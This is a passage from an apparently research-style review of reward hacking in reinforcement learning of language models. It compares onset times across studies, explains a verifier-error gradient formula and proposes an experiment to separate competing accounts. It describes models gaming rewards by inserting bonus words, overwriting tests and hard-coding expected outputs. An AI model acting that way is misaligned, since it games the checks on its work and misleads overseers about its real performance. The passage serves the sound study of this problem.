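Hacking came fastest when the model could gain nothing from the visible task, either because the task was impossible or because the model had already mastered it. When the model could improve honestly, some of the training signal went toward that instead. The study of AI judges also found more hacking on hard problems, but there easy problems protected against it. A correct answer already earns the full reward from an AI judge. Here the hidden word earns a bonus on top of the visible score, so even a perfect honest text can gain from including it.

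In one variation, Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The model still learned to write "silver", and did so more readily, because the rule made a high visible score harder to reach and left the hidden reward in place. A fix can fail in the same way if it penalizes a hack in one part of the score without removing the reward for it.

The results come from one small model, and the post gives a single onset time for each condition, with no repeat runs. A company published the post to launch a programme that gives people free credits for similar experiments. The difference between 47 and 51 steps is too small to interpret on this evidence, but the twofold gap between 38 and 77 is more likely to be real.

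### Hacks that ride along with good answers

Besides the starting rate and the size of the reward, onset can depend on whether a hack tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with one judge that scored answers normally and another that added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, certain words or expressions of blessing. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight combinations of task and feature, with onsets between step 68 and step 478.

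In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature correlated with honest success. Features that were more common in good answers spread earlier. Self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, took more than 450 steps to spread on both tasks. Training on good answers strengthens whatever else those answers contain, so a feature can spread before the model gains much from the bonus itself.

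They also tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. A required format took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus size, whereas both earlier growth models predict a faster climb with a larger bonus. GRPO's adjustment may explain this mismatch because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. When the bonus accounts for most of that spread, it has much the same effect after division, whatever its original size.

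Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of this spillover. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted hacks ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $a$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts, $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks, and $z$ the log-odds of $q$. For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make that group more likely. If training follows the exact gradient, then

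$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a(1-a)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

The squared term grows with $q$, so hacks help reinforce themselves as they become more common. The other term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers.

With three separate softmax scores and no other shared weights, the bracket reduces to $2q - 1$. Hacks would then gain on correct answers only if they already made up more than half of the accepted ones. This agrees with Barzdukas and colleagues' finding that the more common of two equally rewarded patterns wins. In the test-overwriting study, however, hacking took over from a starting rate of 0.09%, although the model was already solving about a fifth of the problems. Shared weights probably explain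 this, since one trick worked on every problem, while each correct solution had to be different. Predicting onset therefore requires some idea of how well the hack transfers, as well as its starting rate.

### One starting rate, many onset times

*SimHack*, a study by researchers at the University of Illinois and Google, has the largest collection of training runs on this question. It covers 325 runs of two Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, with 33 training recipes. A recipe combines a starting model with settings such as the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. Most runs used the `run_tests()` loophole. The onset of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

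The researchers found that a higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset of hacking. With the starting model held fixed, changing the training recipe shifted the onset a great deal. Sampling more answers per problem made hacking start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the exploit. Presenting easy problems first also made it start earlier. Four orderings that the researchers designed and selected with a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orderings with the same prior and exploit.

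Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe. To judge their simulator, the researchers checked how well five real runs predicted the median onset of five others with identical settings. The average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. By a rough calculation, a single run's onset therefore typically falls 40% to 50% from the median. Most of the experiments described so far have three to five runs per condition and some have one, so they can detect a doubling of the onset time but not much less.

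How useful a starting rate is also depends on what counts as a hack. In a second environment, the model could see some of the tests and earn full reward by passing only those. At first, genuine but flawed attempts that happened to pass were fairly common, while programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer. The programs that listed outputs eventually dominated, but a starting rate that combined both kinds would have mostly reflected the flawed attempts.

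### Onset times and the two growth models

None of these studies compares its onset times with both growth models from earlier, so the comparison here is a new calculation from their published figures. In the linear log-odds model, cutting the starting rate adds a fixed delay. Under the plain softmax gradient, the delay is inversely proportional to the starting rate.

GRPO suggests a third possibility. If hacks are the only answers that earn reward and occur with probability $p$, the average reward is $p$ and the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the plain gradient's push by this spread gives

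$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \propto \frac{p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The wait is then proportional to one over the square root of the starting rate, so cutting the rate a hundredfold makes the wait about ten times as long. In the table, each model's speed is set to match the wait for the word "forgotten", then used to predict the waits for the other words.

| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Linear log-odds | Normalised gradient | Plain gradient |
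|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

The observed waits grow faster than the linear model predicts, but much more slowly than the plain gradient predicts. The normalised version comes closest overall, with errors within the scatter that *SimHack* found between repeated runs, but it applies only if Prime Intellect's training normalised rewards in this way. The words also differ in more than frequency. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model told, while "copper" fitted into forest stories without much adjustment.

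The judge experiments look more like the plain gradient. Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 65% of the time and the model's propensity rises from 0.75% to 4%. By the onset rule that Lyu and colleagues used, the wait before onset should shorten by a factor of about 2 under linear log-odds and nearly 7 under the plain gradient. Their fitted formula gives about 5.6. They also tested a timing score with the same form as the linear model. It tracked the onset steps somewhat less closely than exposure did (absolute rank correlation of 0.73 versus 0.84), but with 14 exploits the difference isn't decisive.

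The two studies may not conflict. When hacks are rare and a fifth of honest answers already earn reward, as with the AI judges, the honest answers determine the spread of rewards. Dividing by that spread then changes how fast hacking grows but not how its growth depends on the prior. In the forest stories, the hidden word may have been almost the only thing that varied the reward. If this is right, the growth law depends on the training setup, and a law found in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another.

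### A design that could separate the accounts

The smallest experiment that could separate the accounts has six cells, combining a prior that is ablated, natural or seeded with an exploit that is present or fixed. All six use the same prompts and training recipe. After training, each model from a fixed environment goes through the re-exposure test described earlier.

If the ablation lowers the attempt rate about a hundredfold without making the model worse at programming, the accounts predict the following about attempts.

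| Condition | Incentive account | Latent-prior account | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated prior, exploit present | Hacking takes over at about the usual time | Hacking stays rare however long the run | Hacking takes over late, or not at all if the model never samples it |
| Natural prior, exploit present | Hacking takes over | Hacking takes over | Hacking takes over |
| Seeded prior, exploit present | Hacking takes over at about the usual time | Hacking takes over early | Hacking takes over early |
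| Ablated prior, exploit fixed | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Natural prior, exploit fixed | Near zero | Attempts stay at their low starting rate | Low starting rate, or less if the fix penalises attempts |
| Seeded prior, exploit fixed | Attempts fade | Attempts persist | Attempts fade at a speed that depends on the penalty |
| Exploit reopened after the fix | Equally fast return for all three priors | Fast return if seeded, no return if ablated | The higher the attempt rate at reopening, the faster the return |

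The two natural rows barely distinguish the accounts. The ablated model with a working exploit is the most informative case, followed by the seeded model in a fixed environment. There is already some evidence on the seeded case. Lyu and colleagues note that their seeded strings became rarer unless the judge accepted them, which counts against a tendency that persists regardless of reward, at least when researchers have only recently planted it.

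If single runs vary by 40% to 50%, five runs per cell should reveal a doubling of the onset time, and ten would be safer for smaller differences. Ten runs in each of six cells, plus re-exposure of the 30 models from fixed environments, makes 90 runs. The 4-billion-parameter runs in *SimHack* averaged about 49 GPU-hours each, so all 90 would take roughly 4,400 GPU-hours, or half the compute used for *SimHack*. This leaves out the ablation, which could take far more compute if it meant pretraining a model on filtered text.

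To score these experiments, researchers need a correctness check that the training reward doesn't use. Moya and colleagues prove that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, no amount of data from that checker alone can show whether accepted answers are hacks. Researchers should also count substitute exploits, as in any re-exposure test.

### Delay that looks like prevention

A short run is also most likely to mislead in the ablated cell. In the earlier worked example, cutting the starting rate a hundredfold delayed the onset of hacking by very different amounts under the two growth models. Under the normalised gradient, the delay falls between those two, and onset moves from step 88 to about step 880. A 200-step run would then find almost no hacking, and its designers might conclude that the model cannot learn to hack without a pretrained disposition, when the reward would have produced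 hacking in a longer run. At so low a starting rate, the 200-step run would probably not sample even one hack for the reward to act on.

Wang and colleagues faced this uncertainty with the two combinations that showed no hacking. They suspect that the behaviours were rare and would have needed many more training steps to emerge. The way researchers record such runs can also hide the uncertainty. In *SimHack*, a run that never reaches 50% gets the final step as its onset. This is convenient for ranking recipes, but it doesn't distinguish a run that was about to reach 50% from one that never would have. For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both the simulator and the real runs predicted the median onset with zero error, as would happen if most runs never reached the threshold and were assigned the final step.

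Researchers can guard against this by using several seeding doses instead of one. From the onset times at those doses and the natural onset time, they could infer which growth law applies in that setup and estimate how long the ablated model should take if its lower starting rate were the only difference. If hacking appears at around that time, the ablation has only delayed it. If the run continues well past that point and the rate still hasn't risen, even though the model has sampled some hacks and earned reward for them, then something other than a late start is keeping it low. Runs that end without an onset should go into the analysis as "later than the last step".
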